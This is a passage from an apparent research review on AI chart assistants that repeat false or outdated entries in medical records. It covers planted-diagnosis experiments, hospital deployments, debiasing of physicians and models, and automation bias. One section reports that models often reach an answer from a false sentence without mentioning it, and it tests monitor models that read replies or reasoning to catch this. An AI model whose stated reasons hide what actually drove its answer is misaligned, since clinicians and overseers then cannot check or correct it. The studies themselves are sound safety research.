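BRIE has a similar limit. Its check for invented facts accepted any statement supported by at least one passage in the chart. For several years, "history of pulmonary embolism" would have passed that check for a man who never had one. The benchmark could also penalise a better reply, because its reference answers come from the same notes. If a reference answer included the embolism, a model that recognised the mistake and left it out would score lower on recall. Physicians also checked the reference answers against the chart, but they could not ask the patients.

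### Models reading notes that models wrote

AI scribes now write many of the notes that chart assistants read, and they may reduce copying from earlier notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, found less copied-forward text in notes written with AI but did not check whether those notes were accurate. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses user complaints about wrong diagnoses, missing findings and made-up medication details. These complaints show that such errors happen but do not show how often.

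In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment on what happens when a model reads a patient record that already contains AI-written text. They used the older MIMIC-III records partly because these contain no AI text except what the researchers add. They compared the hospital-course section each model wrote after reading a record with the one the patient's clinician had written.

In the other half of the study, the researchers inserted whole notes rather than a planted diagnosis. For each admission, the reader wrote the section from the original record and then from versions with added AI summaries of the chart so far, passages copied from earlier human notes, or standard template text with no facts about the patient. The inserted notes had the same length and positions in each version and made up between 5% and 50% of the final record. Because each comparison stays within one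 admission, neither a difficult patient nor the greater length of the record can explain a difference.

Copied and template text changed the output little. AI summaries made it slightly worse, and the effect grew as they took up more of the record. When summaries made up half the record, the main reader's output scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a 1-to-5 scale graded by a model, than when random copied passages filled the same space. When summaries made up a quarter, the output of all seven readers overlapped less with the clinician's text than when the record contained copied problem lists instead. The drop was between 0.66 and 1.13 points out of 100, which the paper describes as about half the variation between repeated runs.

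The researchers tested whether AI wording was responsible by having a model rewrite the copied notes without changing their content. The rewritten notes had almost the same effect as the copied ones, so the cause was probably the content of the AI summaries.

"Worse" here means that, with AI summaries in the record, the readers wrote longer sections and included more claims that the clinician's version lacked. The share of claims that contradicted the clinician's version barely changed. A claim that the clinician left out may still be true, so the main effect may have been extra detail that the clinician had not thought worth including. Such detail makes a discharge summary less useful, but it is a less serious fault than factual errors.

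The planted diagnoses are closer to wrong entries. Liu and colleagues chose diseases that appeared nowhere else in the chart. "Related" diagnoses often accompany the patient's main disease, while "unrelated" ones seldom do. The table shows how often each reader's summary included the disease when a note mentioned it as possible and omitted it when the same note left it out. The last column gives another model's accuracy rating for the reader's summaries of the original records.

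| Reader | Related diagnosis repeated | Unrelated diagnosis repeated | Accuracy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The main reader's rates were clearly above zero, but the difference between related and unrelated diagnoses could be due to chance. The two readers with the best ratings repeated the planted diagnosis most often. A reader that captures more of the record may also capture more of its mistakes, but with only six readers this pattern is loose, and Llama 4 Scout does not fit it well.

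The length of the false passage also seemed to matter. When a different model planted the diagnoses, it typically added 5 or 6 words instead of 16, and the main reader repeated those diagnoses less than half as often in the related group. When insertions were 7 to 12 words long, the main reader repeated the two models' diagnoses at similar rates.

The usual quality scores did not detect these errors. Liu and colleagues compared overall scores between summaries with and without the planted diagnosis 70 times. Two comparisons showed a difference at the 95% level, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. The scores average over the whole text, so one added phrase such as "possible endocarditis" hardly affects them, even if it leads a doctor to order a heart scan. A hospital that monitored its summarising tool with such scores would not see these errors spreading.

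One of the researchers, a clinician, reviewed 24 pairs of the main reader's summaries without knowing which summary came from the altered record or what the automated evaluator had decided. The evaluator had found that the diagnosis spread in 12 of the pairs. The clinician agreed with the evaluator on 22 of the 24 pairs, and all ten diagnoses he judged to have spread appeared as "possible".

He disagreed more with the premise that the record did not support the planted diagnoses. He judged only 14 of the 24 unsupported and thought most of the others reasonable for that patient. Seven of the 14 had spread, and he thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

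Those seven were among the 12 pairs in which the evaluator had found spread. If the same proportion held throughout, the main reader would have repeated a truly unsupported diagnosis in roughly 14% of admissions in the related group and 9% in the unrelated group, instead of 24.6% and 16.1%. This correction is rough because it is based on only 12 pairs and one reviewer, but the published rates probably overestimate error.

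The experiment also differs from a test of anchoring. The researchers changed only one note, so the rest of the record did not mention the planted disease and usually gave the reader no explicit reason to reject it. The instructions told the reader to write only from the notes and to preserve any uncertainty in them. A reader that repeated "possible endocarditis" was following those instructions. A junior doctor given the same instructions might have repeated it too, but the study had no human readers for comparison.

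Liu and colleagues have not yet tested what happens once the summary is added to the chart, where a later reader could take it as confirmation of the original note. The reader models were all open and could run on the researchers' own machines, so the rates may not apply to the commercial models that many hospitals use.

### Chart assistants in hospitals

Hospitals have adopted chart assistants quickly, but published evaluations of working tools mostly measure speed, satisfaction and agreement with the chart. None measures how often a tool anchors on a wrong entry.

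Stanford's own assistant, ChatEHR, opened to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to the website of the Shah Lab, which helped build the assistant. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, used a program to check 719 ChatEHR summaries against the patients' records. The average summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. In an earlier sample, the errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers, who had done what, and the purpose of a plan.

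This figure is hard to compare with BRIE's 99.2%, though it looks much worse. A long summary contains many claims, so two errors may be a small share of them, and the program that counts the errors also makes mistakes. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues at Duke used a similar automated check on their assistant and then reviewed 187 claims by hand. The program had flagged 17 as unsupported, but 11 of those were supported by the chart. If the same share of the Stanford program's flags were wrong, the true figure there would be about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary.

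Like BRIE's check, both of these accept any false entry that a summary copies faithfully. Physicians who know the patient can catch such errors. In another Stanford project, a program called MedAgentBrief drafted summaries of hospital stays overnight. The pilot ran for ten weeks on a ward staffed by 11 senior hospital doctors, according to the medical news service epocrates. Stanford University (2026) reports that the doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries and could mark inaccuracies, invented statements and omissions. A doctor might well have marked a wrong diagnosis that the program had copied correctly from an old note. But these categories do not separate the program's own mistakes from those it copied from the chart, so the feedback cannot show how often it repeated a wrong entry.

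The Duke trial offers stronger evidence on the quality of finished work. Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed ten chart tasks, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. They took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. Senior physicians familiar with the patients' charts scored the results without knowing which had involved Scout. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout, and the data were compatible with anything from 0.20 points lower to 0.61 points higher.

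Scout therefore did not make people's answers noticeably less accurate, at least when they were told to verify its work. But the trial did not select charts with known errors. A false entry would also mislead someone who searched by hand, and if both groups believed it, the comparison would show no difference.

The hand review at Duke found six claims that lacked proper support. Two were true but had no adequate citation. The remaining errors included symptoms in the wrong category and, most relevant here, outdated information that more recent notes contradicted. This could be anchoring, where the model relies on an old statement despite newer evidence, or equally a search failure, where the newer notes never reached the model. With at most four such errors, from the charts of five patients, the review shows that the problem occurs in a working tool but not how common it is.

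Researchers who use models to extract data from charts have had the same problem. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes several projects in which a model read up to thousands of notes per patient. The models generally interpreted individual notes well, but irrelevant notes sometimes led to spurious results. In one project, the model extracted many conflicting answers from different notes, and the team had no satisfactory way to reconcile them.

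Old opinions in a chart can also be what a doctor needs. During the ChatEHR pilot, pathologists had applied almost 70 stains to a lymph node biopsy but could not classify the cancer. The assistant found that another hospital had diagnosed a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma. This prompted them to consult a skin pathologist, and they confirmed the diagnosis.

Hospitals could use existing records to measure how often a chart assistant takes up errors that nobody planted. When a clinician corrects an entry, as the emergency physician did with "PE", the chart contains a statement known to be false, its copies and the correction. Researchers could ask the assistant the same question with the false copies present and with them removed, then repeat the test without the correction. The difference in its answers would give the uptake rate. This rate would cover only errors that somebody had noticed,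 and undiscovered errors may be more convincing.

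## What reduces anchoring in physicians and in models

Wrong entries can stay in charts for years, so researchers have tried to make readers harder to mislead. Most attempts with physicians either teach them about biases in general or ask them to reconsider a case. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* instead taught residents which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. The training targeted availability bias, in which a recent case brings the wrong diagnosis to mind. This resembles anchoring on a chart entry because in both, a plausible wrong answer comes first.

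### Teaching residents to tell similar diseases apart

The 91 participants were second-year internal medicine residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. In a two-hour session, some worked through cases of chronic diarrhoea and the others through cases of jaundice. For each case, they wrote a diagnosis and compared it with several alternatives in a table. They listed the findings for and against each disease, and any expected findings that were absent. They then picked out the findings that pointed to only one disease. Finally, they checked their tables against ones completed by four specialists and marked what they had missed.

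A week later, the residents read several cases that came with a diagnosis and estimated how likely each diagnosis was to be right. One of these cases, included to bias them, described either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. They then diagnosed six new cases in what seemed to be a separate study. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three hepatitis, but the correct diagnosis was always something else, such as coeliac disease.

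Each resident had trained on one of two sets of diseases, and for each set, the residents who had trained on the other served as the comparison group. Both groups had therefore spent the same time practising. The table shows average scores, with 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0.5 for a partly correct one.

| | Trained on these diseases | Trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| After reading a look-alike case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
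| Without a look-alike case | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Residents without the relevant training scored 0.12 lower after a look-alike case, while those with the training scored almost the same with or without one. In cases that resembled the planted disease, residents without the training gave that disease as their diagnosis 20% of the time, compared with 10% for those with the training.

The experiment shows that the training helped, but it is less clear that it protected against bias in particular. Training raised scores by 0.16 after a look-alike case (95% interval 0.05 to 0.27) and by 0.05 without one, so the benefit was 0.11 larger in the biased cases. Chance could explain this extra benefit, which the paper reports as the overall difference between "immunised" and "non-immunised" residents (p = 0.17).

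Redelmeier and Ng, in *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, similarly ask whether the training removed the bias or only made the cases easy enough that the bias didn't matter. They also point out that only 91 of 232 eligible residents completed the study, and that doctors would need separate training for each group of diseases. Even the trained residents scored only 0.40, although the cases were designed to be difficult.

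The planted disease was not the right answer in any of the six test cases, so a resident who had simply learned to avoid it would have done well. The Mount Sinai cases with weak clues had the same limitation.

### Why a warning may not be enough

Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, looked more closely at the role of knowledge. They planted diseases in the same way, then measured how well 62 Dutch residents knew the distinguishing findings by giving them at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to a disease. The better-informed half had given the planted diagnosis in 9% of the look-alike cases, compared with 24% for the other half.

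Both groups spent about 79 seconds on each of these cases, about four seconds longer than on the other cases, although nobody had warned them about bias. This small difference suggests that they sensed something was wrong, so a general warning to be careful might have added little.

The less-informed residents may have lacked the knowledge to resolve their doubt. Both inflammatory bowel disease and coeliac disease can cause chronic diarrhoea and weight loss. A resident who knows that an itchy, blistering rash on the elbows suggests coeliac disease has a reason to change a first diagnosis of inflammatory bowel disease. The same knowledge helps a doctor recognise inflammatory bowel disease when the patient does have it, whereas a warning casts doubt on the first diagnosis even when it is right.

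General experience does not reliably provide this protection. In an earlier trial by Mamede's group, second-year residents made more errors from availability bias than first-year residents, according to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*. Instruction in probability may not provide it either. The residents in the study by Phang and colleagues had already learned Bayesian reasoning, the formal method for updating a probability given new evidence, but were still swayed by typical but uninformative symptoms.

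### Reflection, checklists and courses on bias

The table in the Brazilian training came from deliberate reflection, an older method that doctors use while diagnosing a patient. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, doctors give a first diagnosis, list the findings for it, the findings against it and the expected findings that are missing, and then do the same for the alternatives.

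Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, pooled trials of guided reflection and found an improvement of 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.23 to 0.52), enough to move an average doctor to about the 65th percentile. They could not calculate a reliable figure for any other method, including debiasing workshops and checklists.

A later review found a smaller benefit for a broader set of methods. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covered 29 studies of tools that doctors and students can use while working on a case. The tools improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.29) when the analysis excluded three studies in which participants had practised with the tool beforehand. The improvement was not clearly larger for any type of tool or user.

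Trials of reflection have had mixed results. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* and favoured guided reflection. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) then tested it with 186 medical students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, and neither a short nor a long version improved on the students' first impressions. One possible reason is that students know too few distinguishing findings to fill in the table usefully.

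Reflection may also not help doctors judge when they are wrong. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, reflection improved students' diagnoses of skin conditions but hardly changed their confidence. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has little reason to check the chart entry that led to it.

A checklist of possible diagnoses can remind a doctor of a forgotten disease, but it is unlikely to help if the right disease is not on it. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a randomised experiment, found that the benefit of these checklists varied.

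General teaching about bias has some effect in classrooms. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations (0.14 to 0.39) among students of all kinds. But every trial had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and it is uncertain whether the learning carries over to decisions outside the classroom. According to the Brazilian paper, courses have made doctors more aware of biases but have not lowered their measured error rates.

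By the same measure, the Brazilian training improved scores after a look-alike case by about 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the published interval. That is about three times the effect of the average workplace tool, but the two are not directly comparable because the residents had practised on the same diseases that were in the test. Nearly all of this research uses written cases or simulations, as *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* points out, so the size of the benefit for real patients is unknown.

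### Changing what the model reads

Developers can also edit the text before a model receives it. The simplest edit is to remove duplicates. In tests by Cahoon and colleagues, this lowered the cost of running the models but did not make them more accurate.

Removing duplicate text may help more when a model learns from notes than when it reads them to answer a question. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) reports that a clinical language model trained on de-duplicated text recognised disease names better than one trained on the same amount of raw text. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) also reports a benefit for a program that learns to control mechanical ventilation.

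The clean-up may obscure timing. If it keeps only the oldest copy, a disease that clinicians have noted at every visit may look like one they mentioned once, years ago. Tests that ask a model to list a patient's diseases would probably not detect this.

Filtering removes retrieved passages that seem irrelevant. Kim and colleagues' filter, combined with a better search, improved on ordinary retrieval but made many mistakes (an F1 score of 0.62 against experts' judgements). Even with the filter and the better search, experts judged that 36.3% of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited on a set of *JAMA* cases were irrelevant.

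Averages can hide cases in which the improved system loses important information. In 27 of the *JAMA* cases, the share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six. Clinicians also reviewed the models' suggested diagnoses for 40 real dermatology patients. The models missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six patients, whether they used no retrieval, ordinary retrieval or the improved version. These numbers are too small to show harm, but there is no sign in them that filtering prevents the most dangerous errors.

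### Rewriting the patient's account

A program can also rewrite the text before a model answers. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested this in *Same Illness, Different Voice* with 1,000 exam cases. A model retold each case in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money and work troubles and the other by family and tradition. Twelve open models then answered the questions.

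All 12 models did worse with the patients' voices, by 9.6 percentage points on average. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia denied having hallucinations: "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." In the version with a cultural voice, eight of 11 models nevertheless chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations.

Larger models gave more correct answers overall, but the gap between the voices did not shrink with size. The models ranged from 3 to 24 billion parameters, so the result does not apply to the much larger commercial systems. With only 12 models, the study could also have missed a modest effect of size.

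Singh and colleagues call the gap "narrative anchoring", but it is not anchoring in the usual sense, because nothing shows that the models held to an early piece of information. The patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra medical details. The model that wrote them used a setting that produces more varied text. The researchers found no evidence that length or extra details explained the gap, but they could not separate the effect of the patient's voice from the effect of that setting.

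They then compared several remedies in the 11 models that could carry them all out.

| Method | Correct, clinical voice | Correct, patients' voices | Gap (points) | Correct patient-voice answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 | 17.4% |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 | 8.6% |
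| Reasoning and instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 | 18.4% |
| Rewriting as a clinical case | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 | 19.8% |
| Filling in a fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 | 27.5% |

Singh and colleagues emphasise that rewriting halves the accuracy gap between the clinical voice and the patients' voices, while prompts barely change it. But accuracy for the patients' voices was the same with step-by-step reasoning as with rewriting. The gap stayed larger with reasoning only because accuracy for the clinical voice also improved. A hospital that wanted the most correct answers would therefore choose reasoning, while one that mainly wanted equal treatment of patients might prefer rewriting. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test the combination.

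Rewriting also introduced errors. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34% gave a numeric age that the patient had not stated, typically off by eight years. Between 19% and 29% contained an invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose. The rewrites also left out about a sixth of the patient's facts. Filling in a fixed form lost even more, partly because the form had no place for home remedies or exposures. Using the form made the models less accurate than answering directly.

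The rewriting instructions told the model to leave out money, work, family pressure and emotion. This usually removes irrelevant content, but if a patient rations insulin because of its price, it would also remove the explanation for his high blood sugar. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the original account visible to the clinician.

### Warnings and their direction

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues introduced BiasMedQA, an early test of warnings, in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024). They made seven versions of each of 1,273 exam questions, adding to each version one sentence that favoured a wrong answer. In one version, the sentence claimed that most colleagues believed the wrong answer. In another, it said that the doctor had recently seen a similar patient with that diagnosis.

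The researchers tried three remedies: a warning about the particular bias in the question, an example of a model falling for the bias, and that example plus a second in which the model resisted it. The table shows averages over the seven biases for three of the six models, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Plain question | Misleading sentence | With a warning | With one bad example | With a bad and a good example |
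|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 67.3% | 70.9% | 73.1% | 74.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.8% | 44.0% | 48.4% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 31.1% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |

Warnings recovered about two-thirds of the performance GPT-4 had lost and just over a third of what GPT-3.5 had lost. Examples worked better than warnings for GPT-4 but made Mixtral worse. All these models are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly for its test method.

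The study does not show what harm a warning might do. The published scores on plain questions are identical with and without warnings for all six models, so the researchers probably did not rerun those questions. The added sentence also always supported a wrong answer. In a hospital, most colleagues are often right, and a model trained to discount what they say would lose useful information.

One of the warnings was that "the most common diagnosis is not always the correct one". It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.7% to 72.0% on questions with an added sentence that named a wrong answer as the one doctors most often chose. The base-rate instruction in the Mount Sinai study was nearly the opposite, to prioritise common causes, and it halved the strongest models' uptake of weak clues. Each instruction worked because it countered the error built into its test. A developer writing one instruction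 for every patient cannot know whether the next chart will mislead the model towards a common diagnosis or away from one.

Outside medicine, *CogBias* (2026) found in one experiment that debiasing instructions raised accuracy by up to 7.7 points for some biases and lowered it by up to 21 points for others. The paper suggests that the instructions sometimes interfere with sound rules of thumb. General warnings have had mixed results in medicine too. An instruction to ignore irrelevant text had almost no effect. The warning that Zhou and colleagues tested reduced the effect of false statements but may have lowered Gemini's accuracy on unaltered questions.

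### More reasoning and further training

Giving a model more time to reason does not consistently reduce anchoring. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tested general models on several biases, larger reasoning budgets did not reduce bias, and the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version.

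In that paper, a single instruction to restate the anchor before answering worked better, reducing anchoring on all five test items. The effect was modest, anchoring increased in one model, and five items are very few. If the instruction did nothing, all five would still move in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

In the clinical experiments, reasoning often improved accuracy, but it made GPT-5 less likely to correct a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for the right one.

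Further training on medical text has not reliably helped either. In Singh and colleagues' study, the medical model MedGemma 4B had the second-largest gap between the voices. Another medical model, OpenBioLLM, could not reliably follow the rewriting instructions, and its accuracy collapsed when it rewrote the text.

Training aimed at a particular bias looks more promising, but the evidence concerns stereotypes, not diagnosis. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five methods that psychologists use to reduce stereotyped thinking in people. Models learned them from examples in the prompt, from further training or by revising their own answers. Revision, alone or combined with training, ranked best overall and largely preserved performance on reasoning tests. The methods also reduced bias by up to 14.8% on kinds of stereotype that the models had not practised on.

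### Which human methods carry over

Of the methods for reducing anchoring in physicians, warnings have the clearest tested counterpart in models, but the conditions differ. A doctor who takes a course on bias may need the lesson months later, during a busy shift and without knowing that it applies. BiasMedQA put the warning in the same prompt as the misleading sentence and matched it to the bias. This is closer to a colleague pointing at the sentence than to a course, so a larger improvement in models than in doctors does not show that models learn better from warnings.

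Deliberate reflection resembles step-by-step reasoning largely in name. Reflection requires a doctor to write down the evidence against a diagnosis and the findings that are missing. A model allowed to reason for longer may use all of that reasoning to support its first idea. The self-revision that Raj and colleagues tested is closer to reflection, but only for stereotypes. Researchers could test a direct equivalent by having a model fill in the residents' table before it answers.

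"Training" differs even more between the two literatures. The Brazilian residents practised telling a few similar diseases apart, whereas medical models mostly learn from large amounts of general medical text. A closer equivalent would be to train a model on pairs of look-alike cases, such as those in MedEinst, and then test it on new cases with distracting details. A second model trained on a different group of diseases could serve as the comparison, as residents trained on different diseases did in the Brazilian study. The test should include patients who do have the disease that the distracting details suggest, because studies of both physicians and models have mostly left them out.

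Editing the input is better tested in models than in physicians. Most trials in physicians leave the case unchanged and try to change how physicians approach it, but hospitals can also edit what doctors read. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* cites a study that linked limits on copy-paste to better inpatient care. Ly and colleagues propose showing a patient's symptoms before any diagnosis, which a hospital could test by randomly varying what appears first on the screen.

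## Whether clinicians notice when the tool has been misled

A clinician who asks a chart assistant a question sees its answer, perhaps with a short explanation and some links. Many models reason at length before they answer, but the companies that make the leading ones withhold the full text of that reasoning. If a false entry has changed the answer, the clinician has to work this out from the reply or from what they know about the patient.

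In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) measured how often a model's reply gives any sign that the model has been misled. They used 8,627 questions from MedMisBench, the set of exam questions with false statements, and added one false sentence after the answer options. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that favoured a wrong option, for example that new guidelines had cut the minimum length of a manic episode to five days. In the other, it asserted an answer without giving a reason, such as "The correct answer is D."

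The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option that the sentence favoured (uptake), and how often its visible answer did not mention the sentence. R1-14B is a small open model, and gpt-oss-120b is a much larger one.

| Model | Uptake with nothing added | Uptake, fabricated claim | Uptake, bare assertion | Claim not mentioned | Assertion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 10% | 73% |
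| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 52% | 87% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the fabricated claim. The exam format may explain much of this. Someone who writes "The correct answer is D" under a question might well have the answer key, but nobody writes option letters in a chart. The closest thing in a chart is an unexplained entry on a problem list. The pattern also does not hold for every model, since GPT-5 without reasoning was swayed more often by arguments than by assertions in the test by Lopez and colleagues.

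The rates also depend on details of the test. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, the fabricated claims caused GPT-5.4 to get 19.3% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong, about half the rate Zhou and colleagues found with the same model and reasoning setting. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a different prompt and only part of the question set.

The bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's uptake by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority such as a guideline, 53 points when it had no source, and only 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. It would be odd for a patient to know which option is correct, which may explain some of the difference, but Zhou and colleagues also found that clinical claims had much less influence when they came from patients.

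### What an unmentioned statement means

The last two columns of the table come from 1,153 questions in which the false sentence had no named source and the fabricated claim misinterpreted findings in the question. They count every answer, including those in which the model did not follow the false sentence, so they don't show the share of errors a clinician would miss. The published figures allow a rough calculation of that share for GPT-5.4.

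The model followed the fabricated claim 242 times, and only about a dozen of those answers (5%) did not mention it. In nearly all of the 52% of answers that did not mention the claim, the model had not followed it. By contrast, GPT-5.4 followed the bare assertion 734 times, and about 615 of those answers (84%) did not mention it. A clinician reading one of them would have seen an ordinary argument for the wrong option.

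An answer that mentions a fabricated claim may not help the reader much. The program that labelled the answers counted a mention whenever the model repeated the claim, even if the model presented it as its own knowledge. A clinician would then have to recognise that a claim stated as fact was false.

A model's answer can depend on a sentence that the answer never mentions. GPT-5.4 rarely chose the suggested option until the researchers added the sentence, and they changed nothing else in the question. Chance variation between runs is too small to explain this. When the researchers gave R1-14B the unaltered questions again, 5% of its correct answers changed to the suggested option, compared with 69% when they added the fabricated claim and 86% when they added the bare assertion.

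Linzmayer and Elhadad also looked for the false sentence's influence in R1-14B's reasoning, which is fully visible. They selected 40 cases in which the model had reached the suggested answer without mentioning the false sentence in its reasoning. They cut each chain of reasoning off at various points, added the first part to the same question with the false sentence removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. Because the false sentence was no longer in the prompt, anything that pushed the model towards the suggested answer had to come from the reasoning it was continuing.

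To reach the suggested option at least half the time, the model typically needed about the first third of the reasoning with the fabricated claim and nearly three-quarters with the bare assertion. The claim seems to have influenced how the model interpreted the case from early on, while the assertion had its effect closer to the conclusion. However, the 40 cases were selected and came from one small model, and models may also commit to an answer late in ordinary reasoning.

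Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found that other commercial models also often failed to mention misleading hints when explaining their answers. The researchers added a hint naming a wrong option to 100 exam questions. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half.

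Afolabi and colleagues also took the details that a model had cited in its explanation and deleted them from the question one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the stated reasons often had little to do with the choice. This is weaker evidence than the unmentioned hints, because a sound diagnosis usually rests on several findings and should not change when one is removed.

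A second program could read the answers and flag the suspicious ones. Linzmayer and Elhadad tried this with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, giving it the original question but not the false sentence. They set it to flag no more than 5% of the answers to unaltered questions. Even with a description of what to look for, it caught only 19% of GPT-5.4's misled answers. When it could read the full reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, it caught 78% of that model's misled answers. They wrote the description after studying the same data, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

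If, for illustration, 50 of every 1,000 answers had followed a false statement, a monitor reading GPT-5.4's replies would catch about 10 of them and raise about 48 false alarms. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. Given the open model's reasoning, the monitor would catch 39 with the same number of false alarms, which is a practical reason for hospitals to ask vendors for access to the reasoning.

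### What physicians do with faulty advice

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

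Those radiologists had no particular reason to distrust the product. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

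| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Three physicians scored each participant's reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

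These averages appear to cover all six cases, and the group with altered suggestions still received good advice on three of them. If they did as well as the other group on those three, they chose the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That is nearly 29 points below the other group, even though some participants never looked at the suggestions.

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of this loss came from being misled. The physicians with altered suggestions also lacked the good advice that the others had. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 75% of these cases correctly (an invented figure), the errors would have accounted for about 13 points of the loss and the missing advice for the rest. The mammogram experiment has the same limitation because it also compares wrong suggestions with right ones.

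Even so, 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to the planted errors. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. By the same rough calculation, they still chose the correct diagnosis in most cases with planted errors, so they were not accepting everything they read.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical tools now cite their sources, partly so that clinicians can check the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology used such citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval-based assistant, and passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported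 CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was right, and could then change their own answer.

The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, which were the assistant's own errors rather than planted ones, and changed 23 right answers to wrong. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions (92%) where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

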